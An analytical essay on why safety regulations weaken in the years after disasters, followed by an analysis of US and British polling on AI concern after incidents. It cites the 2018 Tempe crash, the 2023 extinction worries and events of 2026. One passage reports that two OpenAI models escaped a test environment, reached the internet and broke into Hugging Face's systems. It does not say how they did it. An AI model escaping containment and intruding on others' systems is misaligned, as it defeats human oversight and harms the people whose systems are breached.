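Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, killing 50 people. Eighteen months later, Congress passed an act requiring airline first officers, or co-pilots, to hold the same certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Until then, regional airlines had often hired pilots with as few as 250 hours, according to *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026), an article from the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union. The FAA put the requirement into its regulations in 2013, with lower minimums of 1,000 or 1,250 hours for graduates of approved college courses and 750 for military pilots.

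The Colgan crash was weak evidence for the 1,500-hour rule. The Air Current, a trade publication, notes that both pilots had well over 1,500 hours when they crashed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, made 25 new recommendations, and none concerned flying hours. The FAA found no measurable relationship between the requirement and accidents, but Congress had required the agency to adopt it. The idea may have caught on because the captain mentioned, in the cockpit transcript, that Colgan had hired him with about 625 hours.

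Airlines tried to loosen the rule. In 2022 Republic Airways asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy fly with 750 hours. The FAA refused because the plan did not offer an equivalent level of safety, according to Senator Duckworth's office (*Duckworth Announces Opposition to Bryan Bedford's Nomination to be FAA Administrator*). In 2023 Senator John Thune proposed what he called a "narrow revision", the magazine FLYING reported. In the House, ALPA (2024) got a provision removed on the floor that would have counted simulator training towards the required hours. Senators also pushed hard for changes, but the negotiators dropped them to get a deal, according to the trade magazine AIN (2024). The House passed the final FAA act by 387 to 26 in May 2024, with an amendment that kept the rule, according to Chautauqua Today, a local news site.

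President Trump later nominated Bryan Bedford to lead the FAA. Bedford had run Republic when it asked for the exemption, and at his hearing he declined to commit to keeping the rule. Families of the Colgan victims opposed him, but the Senate confirmed him 53 to 43, nearly along party lines (Askarinam, 2025, *Senate confirms Bryan Bedford as new FAA head*). Five months later, Bedford told a Senate committee that he supported the 1,500-hour requirement.

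The requirement still stands almost 18 years after the crash, but some passengers may now take flights it doesn't cover. SkyWest, a regional airline, set up a subsidiary that flies 30-seat jets under the rules for small commuter operators, which are less strict about co-pilots' experience. In 2025 the subsidiary won approval to run scheduled passenger flights, without any change to the text of the requirement.

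Delays at the FAA have also protected the rule. The 2024 act gave the agency until November 2024 to set requirements for a new airline training programme for pilots seeking the lower-hours certificate. *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, found that the FAA had written the requirements but not issued them, and had no timetable for doing so. Slow rule-making usually hurts supporters of a safety rule, but here it held up something airlines wanted.

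### The deadline that Congress lifted for Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One provision required every airliner the FAA certified after 27 December 2022 to have a crew-alerting system that met the latest standards. Boeing still had two versions of the MAX to certify, and the provision would have forced it to redesign their cockpits extensively, as Fox Business reported in *Congress includes waiver for Boeing's new 737 MAX jets*.

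Congress removed the deadline a week before it arrived. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2022), Boeing had more than 1,000 orders for the two versions, and some aviation unions had warned of lost jobs. The families of the dead opposed the waiver, as did Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, and Peter DeFazio, whose House committee had investigated the crashes. Congressional leaders put the waiver in a $1.7 trillion spending bill, which members had to accept or reject as a whole (The Columbian).

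Senator Maria Cantwell added a condition to the waiver that required Boeing to fit all existing MAX aircraft with two safety improvements at its own expense, according to the same Reuters story, carried by Hospitality Ireland. Airlines have three years to complete the work, starting when the FAA certifies the larger of the two new versions, so a delay in certification also delays the deadline.

Congress kept most of the 2020 act, though Boeing won relief from one requirement, which had never applied to any aircraft. The FAA has thanked Congress for extending several of the act's provisions, and the 2024 act added ethics training for manufacturers' employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization*.

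### After the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter on a training flight hit an American Airlines jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA acted well before Congress did. It soon restricted helicopter traffic, later banned helicopters and airplanes from sharing the airspace around the runways, and cut arrivals from 36 to 30 an hour (The Washington Times, 2026). In September 2026 the NTSB was still dissatisfied with the FAA's response to a third of the 33 recommendations the FAA had received (Funk, *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision*, 2026). Two months later a task group reported that safety gaps remained, including a conflict over altitudes on the helicopter routes (AIN, *Task Group*, 2026).

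The collision also showed that an older rule had weakened. Aircraft near busy airports must broadcast their position with a system called ADS-B Out, but the military had an exception for sensitive government missions. The helicopter's crew had the system off even though they were only training, and investigators found that the system would not have worked anyway. In *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats accuse the military of exploiting the exception near Washington and other busy airports.

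The Senate and House each passed a bill and then spent months trying to reconcile the two. On 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after the 2025 DCA collision, committee leaders announced an agreement and planned to attach it to a year-end package, probably a bill to fund the government, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). Congress had not yet voted on it. The agreement would require aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The deadline is 2031, around six years after the collision (Blair, 2026, *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan safety deal following deadly 2025 DCA plane crash*).

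The drafters seem to have anticipated that the rules could weaken over time. The bill would end the exception for routine and training flights, make the FAA review the remaining exceptions every year, and order audits of how often agencies use them. The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA's *For the Families of 5342 and All of Us Making Aviation Fly* (2026) describes how victims' families and flight attendants repeatedly went to the Capitol to press for it. But there was already pressure in the other direction. In November 2026 the same union protested that the military wanted to resume helicopter training in the Washington airspace (*AFA Statement on Military Seeking to Resume Training in Washington Airspace*).

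### Train brakes and oil wells

In September 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress ordered railways to install positive train control, which brakes a train automatically when the driver misses a signal or goes too fast, by the end of 2015. As the deadline approached, most railways were not ready, and several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some dangerous chemicals rather than break the law.

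In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two further years for railways that had made enough progress. It did this even though an Amtrak train had derailed five months earlier on a curve in Philadelphia at about twice the speed limit, killing eight people. Positive train control would have slowed the train, but Amtrak had not yet switched it on there.

But it may have helped save the rule. Congress set a new deadline instead of repealing the requirement, and by the end of 2020, 12 years after Chatsworth and five years late, the system covered all of the roughly 57,500 miles of track that required it. Freight railways say they spent more than $10 billion on it.

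An agency issued the rule on offshore wells, and later administrations changed it without going through Congress. In April 2016, six years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the US Interior Department set standards for monitoring wells from shore and for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. The Trump administration loosened the rule in May 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of its requirements in August 2023, including one to send data on equipment failures to the regulator.

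The department said its 2019 revision kept 274 of the original rule's 342 provisions, or 80%. That percentage is a poor measure of safety, since one provision on testing blowout preventers could matter more than twenty on paperwork. Still, the new administration revised the rule rather than repealing it, even though it wanted more drilling.

### The chemical accident rule

A fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded in April 2013 and killed 15 people, most of them volunteer firefighters and other emergency responders. In January 2017, a week before President Obama left office, the EPA published stricter rules for sites that store dangerous chemicals. Companies would have to hire outside auditors after an accident and investigate its root causes, and some industries would have to study safer technologies.

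The rule has changed direction with every change of president since:

- In June 2017 the Trump administration postponed it until February 2019. In August 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the postponement, and the rule took effect.
- In December 2019 the EPA repealed most of the new duties to prevent accidents, including the three above.
- In March 2024, under President Biden, the EPA brought many of them back and added others, with most deadlines in 2027.
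- In March 2025, under President Trump again, the EPA announced that it would reconsider the 2024 version.

Companies have therefore had little reason to spend money on compliance. The EPA repealed the most expensive requirements in the 2017 version before their 2021 deadline. A firm that hired auditors early would have paid for something its competitors avoided.

The rule was also only loosely connected to the explosion. The depot had held ammonium nitrate, which the EPA never added to the list of chemicals the programme covers. In 2016 federal investigators concluded that somebody had started the fire deliberately, and opponents cited that finding when they asked the EPA to reconsider. The Colgan rule was just as weakly connected to its accident but survived, so a poor fit with the incident cannot fully explain what happened to the EPA rule.

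### Nuclear phase-outs after Fukushima

Germany responded to the Fukushima accident of March 2011 by deciding to close all its nuclear reactors. In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a plan to close them, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident. After Fukushima it closed eight of the 17 reactors almost at once, and parliament set dates for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023, three and a half months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted energy supplies. The government also agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

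Belgium adopted a nuclear phase-out law in 2003, and its government recommitted to the phase-out after Fukushima. In 2022, as gas prices soared, ministers decided to keep two reactors running for ten more years. Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025, 14 years after the accident. The Swiss voted in 2017 to ban new nuclear plants, and in 2025 their government proposed lifting the ban. Japan's government announced in 2012 that it aimed to do without nuclear power by the end of the 2030s. A new government dropped the goal in 2014.

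These countries all faced higher energy prices, and American support for nuclear power also appears to depend on how badly people think they need the electricity. Germany differed in how many reactors it had already closed. When the price shock came in 2022, only three were still running, and their owners had planned staffing and fuel around closure. Belgium could still reverse course on its newest reactors. But Germany also had a large anti-nuclear movement that began decades before Fukushima, and a party in government that had grown out of it, so the early closures may not fully explain the difference.

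### Meat and vegetables

In early 1993 undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box infected more than 700 Americans with a dangerous strain of E. coli, and four children died. The Department of Agriculture responded in 1994 by banning the sale of raw ground beef that contained the strain. The meat industry sued and lost. In 1996 the department required meat plants to identify each point in their process where contamination could occur, control it and keep records. Until then inspectors had relied mainly on looking at, touching and smelling carcasses.

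Large plants had to comply by 1998 and the smallest by 2000. The department also limited how often samples could test positive for Salmonella, and tried to shut down a Texas plant, owned by Supreme Beef, that repeatedly failed. The company sued, and in December 2001 an appeals court ruled that the department could not close a plant for failing the Salmonella tests alone. The rest of the system stayed in place, and in 2012 the department extended its ban on the E. coli strain to six more. Parents of victims had founded an organisation in 1993 to campaign for safer meat, and it was still doing so decades later.

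The food safety act that followed the 2006 spinach outbreak ordered the FDA to require better records for high-risk foods, so that investigators could quickly trace contaminated produce to the farm it came from. The FDA finished the tracing rule in November 2022, after a consumer group sued over the delay, and set a compliance date of January 2026. In March 2025 it announced a 30-month extension. Congress then told the FDA not to enforce the rule before July 2028, almost 22 years after the outbreak.

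The FDA extended the deadline even though large companies had complied early. It said this was partly because firms that were ready still depended on firms that were not. A shop can trace a lettuce only if the farm, the packer and the wholesaler have all passed on the right codes.

The same act also set minimum frequencies for inspecting food plants, but in January 2025 congressional auditors reported that the FDA had not met its inspection targets since fiscal year 2018.

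### Health powers and cyberattack reports

By the end of 2021, the COVID-19 pandemic had led more than half of American states to limit the emergency or public health powers of governors, health officers or local boards. Kentucky's legislature limited many of its governor's emergency orders to 30 days unless legislators agreed to extend them. In Pennsylvania, voters amended the state constitution in May 2021 so that a disaster declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature approves an extension. Federal courts also imposed limits. In January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested.

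The limits on health powers came about a year after the first lockdowns, while people were still dying of the disease. Most theories of focusing events would have predicted stronger health powers. The people who organised after 2020 had lost income, schooling or freedom of movement to the restrictions, and they knew what they had lost. Some of their gains will be hard to undo, because reversing Pennsylvania's amendment would take votes in two successive legislatures and another referendum.

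After a ransomware attack shut the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel line, in May 2021, Congress passed a law requiring companies in critical industries to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The law gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) two years to propose detailed rules and another 18 months to finish them. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, estimating that the rules would cover about 316,000 organisations. It missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. The reporting duty does not begin until a final rule takes effect.

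Within three weeks of the attack, the Transportation Security Administration, which also oversees pipelines, ordered their operators to report incidents. It used an existing emergency power, so it did not need to consult the public first. The order covers one industry and lapses unless the agency renews it. For at least four years after the attack, it did more than the statute.

### When the weakening came

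The table dates the main case of each kind of erosion from the incident, or from the discovery of the outbreak.

| Way the rule weakened | Rule | What happened | Time since the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Chemical accident rule | EPA removed most prevention duties | 6 years 8 months |
| Repeal | Offshore well rule | Interior Department changed about a fifth of the provisions | 9 years 1 month |
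| Repeal | Belgian nuclear phase-out | Parliament abolished it | 14 years 2 months |
| Delay | Chemical accident rule | EPA postponed it, until a court intervened | 4 years 2 months |
| Delay | Cyberattack reporting | CISA missed its deadline | 4 years 5 months |
| Delay | Train braking | Congress added three to five years | 7 years 1 month |
| Delay | Produce tracing | Congress barred enforcement until 2028 | 19 years 2 months |
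| Waiver | Cockpit alerts on new aircraft | Congress lifted the deadline for Boeing | 4 years 2 months |
| Weak enforcement | Food safety act | FDA fell short of inspection targets | About 11 years |
| Court ruling | Salmonella limits for meat | Judges barred closures based on tests alone | 8 years 11 months |

None of these changes came within four years of the incident. By then, a shift in opinion that faded as fast as the one after the Gulf oil spill would have almost disappeared. If fading concern were enough to weaken a rule, most of these rules would have weakened sooner, although a rule that takes years to write cannot weaken until it is in place.

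Two kinds of event seem to have set the timing: a new president and an approaching deadline. A new president took office before the changes to the chemical and offshore rules, which supports the finding of Berry, Burden and Howell that a change of party in power puts programmes at risk. Congress acted on the train brakes two months before the deadline and on the Boeing cockpits a week before, while the FDA announced its tracing extension ten months ahead. A firm can hope that others will solve the problem until a deadline is near. It can then warn of grounded aircraft or cancelled trains, and legislators who refuse to help will get the blame.

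A rule with a distant compliance date predictably becomes vulnerable as that date approaches. Longer deadlines give firms time to adapt, but they also delay the fight over the rule until the public has forgotten the accident.

### Do organised defenders protect a rule?

Wilson's account implies that a safety rule needs organised defenders, and the Colgan rule fits this well. The families of Flight 3407 have watched it since 2009. In January 2014, less than two weeks after new safety rules took effect, airlines and their allies criticised them, and the families answered in public, according to a SMART Union news post. A few years later the transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, assured the families in person that the 1,500-hour requirement would not change (ATW's *US DOT secretary Chao sees 1,500-hr. pilot rule staying*). After Bedford's confirmation, the Families of Flight 3407 wrote that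 they would be "watching their actions very closely".

The families of the 346 people killed in the Boeing crashes were organised and had the support of a famous pilot and a committee chairman, but they still lost the fight over the Boeing waiver. One difference is that the Colgan families had an ally with money at stake, the pilots' union ALPA, since a rule that limits the number of qualified pilots tends to raise their pay. The Air Current reports that regional co-pilots started at about $21 an hour in 2009 and that two airlines offered $90 in 2022. The GAO found that the average rate for a first-year co-pilot rose from about $52 in 2021 to $93 in 2024. It links those raises to competition for pilots after the pandemic, so the rule was only part of the cause, but ALPA's members had reason to like the result.

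In the Boeing case, some unions supported the waiver because a redesign threatened jobs, so the victims' families were opposing a company that had support from workers and faced an imminent deadline. The airlines that wanted cheaper co-pilots had a weaker case for relief. They could argue that small towns were losing flights, and one large airline told the GAO that it had withdrawn regional service from 29 airports in 2022. But by 2024 the pilot supply was recovering, which made relief seem less urgent.

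Defenders also won in court in 2018, when environmental groups and several states persuaded judges to restore the chemical accident rule. But a court can only check whether an agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons, so the ruling could not stop the EPA from repealing the same requirements the following year with a fuller explanation.

On this evidence, bereaved families can keep a rule on the agenda for decades, but they succeed most reliably when someone else profits from the rule. The meat rules are a partial exception, because the parents' group had no obvious commercial ally at first. Large meat companies may later have preferred strict national rules to another outbreak that hurt sales of all beef.

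### Do sunk costs protect a rule?

Patashnik's argument about investments implies that a rule becomes more secure once firms have spent money complying with it. The clearest example is train braking, where railways fought the deadline in 2015, when much of the work lay ahead, but now use the system routinely. Meat plants likewise rebuilt their procedures around the 1996 rule, and later disputes were over testing standards. The chemical accident rule, on which firms had spent the least, has been the least stable.

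Sunk investment does not explain several cases. The 1,500-hour rule involves none, and it costs airlines money with every new hire, which should give them a permanent reason to oppose it, yet it remains in force. Boeing's large sunk costs were in the old cockpit design, so they worked against the cockpit rule. Airlines that already flew the MAX would also have had to train pilots for a second kind of cockpit. Germany closed reactors that could have run profitably for years, and paid compensation.

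The effect of sunk costs may therefore depend less on their size than on whether the rule creates an investment or destroys one. Repealing a requirement to add equipment would waste the money spent on it, while opponents of a requirement to abandon equipment can still save their investment if they stop the rule in time. This would explain why the Belgian law was vulnerable as long as reactors still ran, and why Boeing fought for two specific aircraft while leaving most of the 2020 act alone.

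### What chosen cases cannot prove

These rules are well known partly because people fought over them. A rule that airlines or food companies accepted without complaint would not produce hearings, lawsuits and news stories, so it is unlikely to appear in this list. Nearly all the rules here weakened, but that share is not a reliable estimate of how often rules weaken in general.

The cases are also not independent, so counting each as a separate confirmation would exaggerate the evidence. The change of president in January 2017 affected both the chemical rule and the offshore rule, and the energy crisis of 2022 affected every European phase-out. Nearly all the safety rules are American, and laws may be easier to repeal in countries where the government controls the legislature.

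The cases also cannot separate the effect of organised defenders from that of sunk costs, because the two often occur together. Rules that require expensive equipment also create suppliers and trained workers who will defend them. With about ten histories and at least four possible causes, including party control and energy prices, almost any explanation can fit if exceptions are allowed.

How long a rule lasts is also a poor measure of whether it works. ALPA credits the package that included the 1,500-hour rule with a 99.8% fall in airline deaths, comparing the two decades before it with the years after it to 2024. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026) describes the Washington collision as the first fatal accident to a major American passenger flight since Colgan. But Congress also changed the rules on pilots' rest, training and records in 2010,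 and nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the 1,500-hour rule.

A stronger test would start from a complete list, such as every recommendation the NTSB made after fatal accidents over twenty years. Researchers could record which became binding rules, who defended each rule, and what compliance cost before and after its deadline. They could then follow every one, including those nobody contested.

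## Attention and opinion after AI incidents

Few rules written after AI incidents are old enough to have a history like the 1,500-hour rule's. Public opinion about AI has a longer record because pollsters have repeated some questions for years. Some of those surveys cover self-driving cars and began before the best-known fatal crash.

### Self-driving cars after the Tempe crash

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018), 63% of drivers surveyed by the American Automobile Association (AAA) in December 2017 said they would be too afraid to ride in a driverless car, and 73% said so in April 2018, a few weeks after the crash. The April survey covered 1,014 drivers and had a margin of error of 4 points (The Detroit Bureau,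 2018), so chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point rise.

A year after the crash, 71% of Americans surveyed were afraid of self-driving cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds* (2019). The increase in fear had shrunk from 10 points to 8, which would imply a half-life of two and a half to three years, but the two-point change is smaller than the margin of error. The data fit a half-life of eight months about as well as they fit no decline.

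The baseline is just as uncertain. AAA found 78% of drivers afraid in early 2017 and 63% in December, a 15-point fall that was larger than the rise after Tempe. The crash's effect was larger than ten points if fear would otherwise have kept falling, and smaller if the December reading was unusually low. Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* also describes a second fatal accident that March, involving a Tesla in its semi-autonomous "Autopilot" mode. Younger drivers reacted most. The share of millennials who would not ride in a self-driving car rose from 49% to 64%, according to MIT Technology Review.

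The later figures come from Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* (2024) and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after Tempe | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

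By 2022 fear was well below its level before the Tempe crash. It then rose 13 points in a year, more than it had after Tempe. AAA's 2024 report mentioned several well-publicised incidents involving the technology. Two years after the rise, fear was 6 points above its 2022 level, which implies a half-life of just under two years for the new response. The long fall between 2019 and 2022 is less certain because the later surveys let drivers answer that they were unsure, as 25% did in 2024. If the earlier surveys did not offer that answer, some of the fall came from the change of format.

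Passengers returned to the DC-10 within two months of the Sioux City crash, while fear of self-driving cars hardly changed in a year. Experience may account for some of the difference, since most people have flown and very few had ridden in a driverless car. A public affairs director at AAA Oregon/Idaho expected some fears to subside quickly once people had tried one. An early AAA survey reported by Automotive Fleet found that drivers whose cars had semi-autonomous features were 75% more likely to trust the technology, although people who buy those features may have trusted it more to begin with. The two measures also differ, because travel agents recorded bookings and AAA asked people about a hypothetical ride.

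### The 2023 wave of concern about extinction

Fear that AI could wipe out humanity has also had time to rise and fall. In the few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. People were responding to warnings and a striking new product, as no AI system had caused a disaster.

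The polling firm YouGov had been asking Britons for years to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov (2023) found that 17% chose robots or AI, up from 7% in February 2022 and 5% in 2016. The share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime did not rise, so people seem to have changed their minds about the likely cause of extinction but not about how likely it is.

The most useful US series is YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which asks about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines respondents who were very or somewhat concerned. The second reading comes from YouGov's repeat of the question in November 2023, the third from MarketingProfs, and the last two from YouGov (2025).

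| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points in 20 months. The half-life of the response depends on the level of concern before ChatGPT, which the series does not include. If 30% of Americans would have been concerned anyway, the response shrank from 16 points to 6, a half-life of about 14 months. If 20% would have been, the half-life was more than two years. Neither half-life would have predicted the six-point rebound in 2025. The later surveys covered only about 1,100 people each, so some of that rise could be noise, but at least half of the earlier decline had probably reversed by June 2025.

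*Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in March 2026, described 2023 as a period that had ended, with people having started to use AI for work and school and moved on. This may be right about public conversation, but it was already out of date about public opinion, because concern had nearly returned to its 2023 level nine months earlier.

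A poll from just before the events of summer 2026 helps reconcile the two. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked it among their top two issues. A similar gap opened after the Gulf oil spill.

General concern about AI did not follow the extinction series. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives six annual readings of the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Overall concern has not faded since the jump, but opposite trends in two age groups offset each other within the total. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell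 from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Gallup asked a similar question and found a different pattern. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in May 2026. So the 2023 response mostly faded and then came back on Gallup's question, while it lasted on the other.

### The events of July and September 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI took responsibility, according to a chronology by the programmer Willison (2026). Two of OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, had left an internal test environment, reached the open internet and got into Hugging Face's systems without either company knowing at first.

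The escape was over by the time the public heard about it, as in a plane crash, but the information came out in stages, more like the Gulf spill. Hugging Face followed its first notice with a 23-page account, and OpenAI added details and promised a fuller report in the coming weeks. A week after OpenAI's admission, a reporter at Fortune (2026) called the event the first significant autonomous AI hack. On the same day, Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about models going rogue would steer regulators towards the wrong fixes.

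In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

A resignation is a warning, and in this case nobody died and there was no wreckage to film or leak to stop. Nearly all the evidence in the earlier sections about how responses fade comes from events that hurt people, so it may be a poor guide to a story about what researchers believe. The closest comparison is 2023.

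### How far the September warning spread

Coxon's post on the social network X passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. These totals cover different lengths of time and count views rather than people, but those limitations are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

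Lichtenberg counts Coxon's warning about AI as at least the fifth such exit or mass statement since 2023, and it got by far the most attention. Searches for Ebola, by contrast, tended to reach lower peaks in later outbreaks. He gives two explanations. One is that public opinion had already turned against AI data centres, which he dates to February and March 2026, so the audience was already hostile. The other is an availability cascade, like the one Kuran and Sunstein saw at Love Canal. He notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is no evidence of whether Coxon was right. July's incident and Hubinger's endorsement may also have drawn attention to the warning, and a single case isn't enough to separate the effects of these factors.

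View totals also can't show how fast attention faded, which requires daily figures. If views of the post had declined like views of a crash article, halving every day and a half, about 90% of them would have come within five days. A post that collected 100 million views in its first few days fits that pattern, but it would also fit a slower decline if the total kept rising for weeks.

Surveys suggest that awareness lasted longer than the burst of views. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, nearly two weeks after the first posts, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. But other news had arrived in between, including an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that urged the leading companies to slow down together.

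Search data need particularly careful interpretation. Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks, and dropped back to their earlier slow growth on 2 August. No AI incident explains this. One suggestion was that people were responding to a European Union consultation on its AI law, but the consultation opened on 6 June, a day after the jump, and its end date does not match the drop either.

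Public attention rarely rises and falls as abruptly as these searches did. After crashes, hurricanes and celebrity deaths, it peaks within days and then declines gradually. A change in how Google counted searches, or automated searching, would produce this pattern, but nobody has established the cause. Polls showed concern about extinction rising between March and June 2025, and an analyst who knew only that could easily have matched the rise to the searches and reported a public response to some event that spring. Comparing searches with news stories or opinion polls from the same weeks gives some protection against this mistake, but here the polls would have made it more convincing.

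### What the polls found in autumn 2026

Pollsters produced a great many surveys in September. The questions differ so much that the results are easiest to follow in date order.

- On 16 September Politico published a poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 48% thought development should pause and that 26% suspected AI leaders of using the warnings as a marketing stunt.
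- Two days later CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted development to slow down but not to stop.
- Between 17 and 20 September Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said a slowdown would be good.
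- Between 18 and 21 September the Economist/YouGov poll asked how serious the risks of AI were. The answer was "very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).
- In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after that month's warnings.
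- On 30 September came Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Independent safety standards for AI companies had the support of 86%, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed.
- On 8 October Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also reported that eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.
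- Between 9 and 13 October a poll by Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post found that most Americans thought AI was bad for society, as ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) put it. The figure was 57% in News Radio 920 AM's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026).

Quinnipiac's 73% is the figure most likely to mislead. Its question asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is much easier to agree with than the "will cause the end" wording YouGov used in June 2025, when 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race. The 30-point gap between the two polls, taken 15 months apart, may therefore not reflect a rise in concern. In December, before any of the events of 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, and 75% were concerned. *The British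 reserve* (Ipsos, 2026) found that Britons are more nervous about AI than people in most countries, so this is not a baseline for Americans, but it does show that a question of this kind can get an answer above 70% without an incident.

The pollsters also recruit people differently. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that began from random samples and left out polls whose members sign up themselves, because those can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. YouGov's panel members also sign up themselves. Its trends are still useful, since a constant bias mostly cancels out when the same panel answers the same question twice, but its percentages should not be compared with Quinnipiac's.

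That leaves very few fair comparisons of the periods before and after the July incident. The table includes two that are only approximate.

| What people said | Before July 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% in September |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | Below 39% in every reading since March | 36% in August, 39% in September |
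| AI is developing too fast (Economist/YouGov, then AP-NORC) | 71% in May | 64% in October |
| AI could threaten humanity (YouGov in Britain, then Quinnipiac in the US) | 75% in an earlier December | 73% in September |

Only the first row has known figures from the same pollster's question both before and after the July incident, and it shows no increase. Quinnipiac called the result little changed. The three-point rise between August and September in the second row could be due to chance, because a poll of 1,277 people has a margin of error of 3 points and the difference between two such polls has a larger one. The two percentages behind the apparent fall in the third row probably aren't comparable, because the May figures leave no room for people who were unsure.

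Even after a summer in which AI models had acted on their own, Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. If the July incident had been the main source of public worry, the second figure would probably be higher.

### Recurring incidents or an older trend

Americans are worried about AI in late 2026, and there are two explanations for why the worry has not faded. One is that each incident or warning revives concern before it fades, much as a new plane crash leads people to read about earlier ones. The other is that concern was already high or rising for reasons that have little to do with incidents, and a burst of attention in July and September 2026 added to it.

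The second account fits general attitudes better. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, a year before the Hugging Face incident. The share was 46% at the start of April 2026, and by then 75% wanted AI to be more regulated (YouGov, 2026). Gallup's figure rose by eight points between 2025 and May 2026, and Pew's figure for adults under 30 had been climbing since 2024. In September, the news site Axios wrote in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

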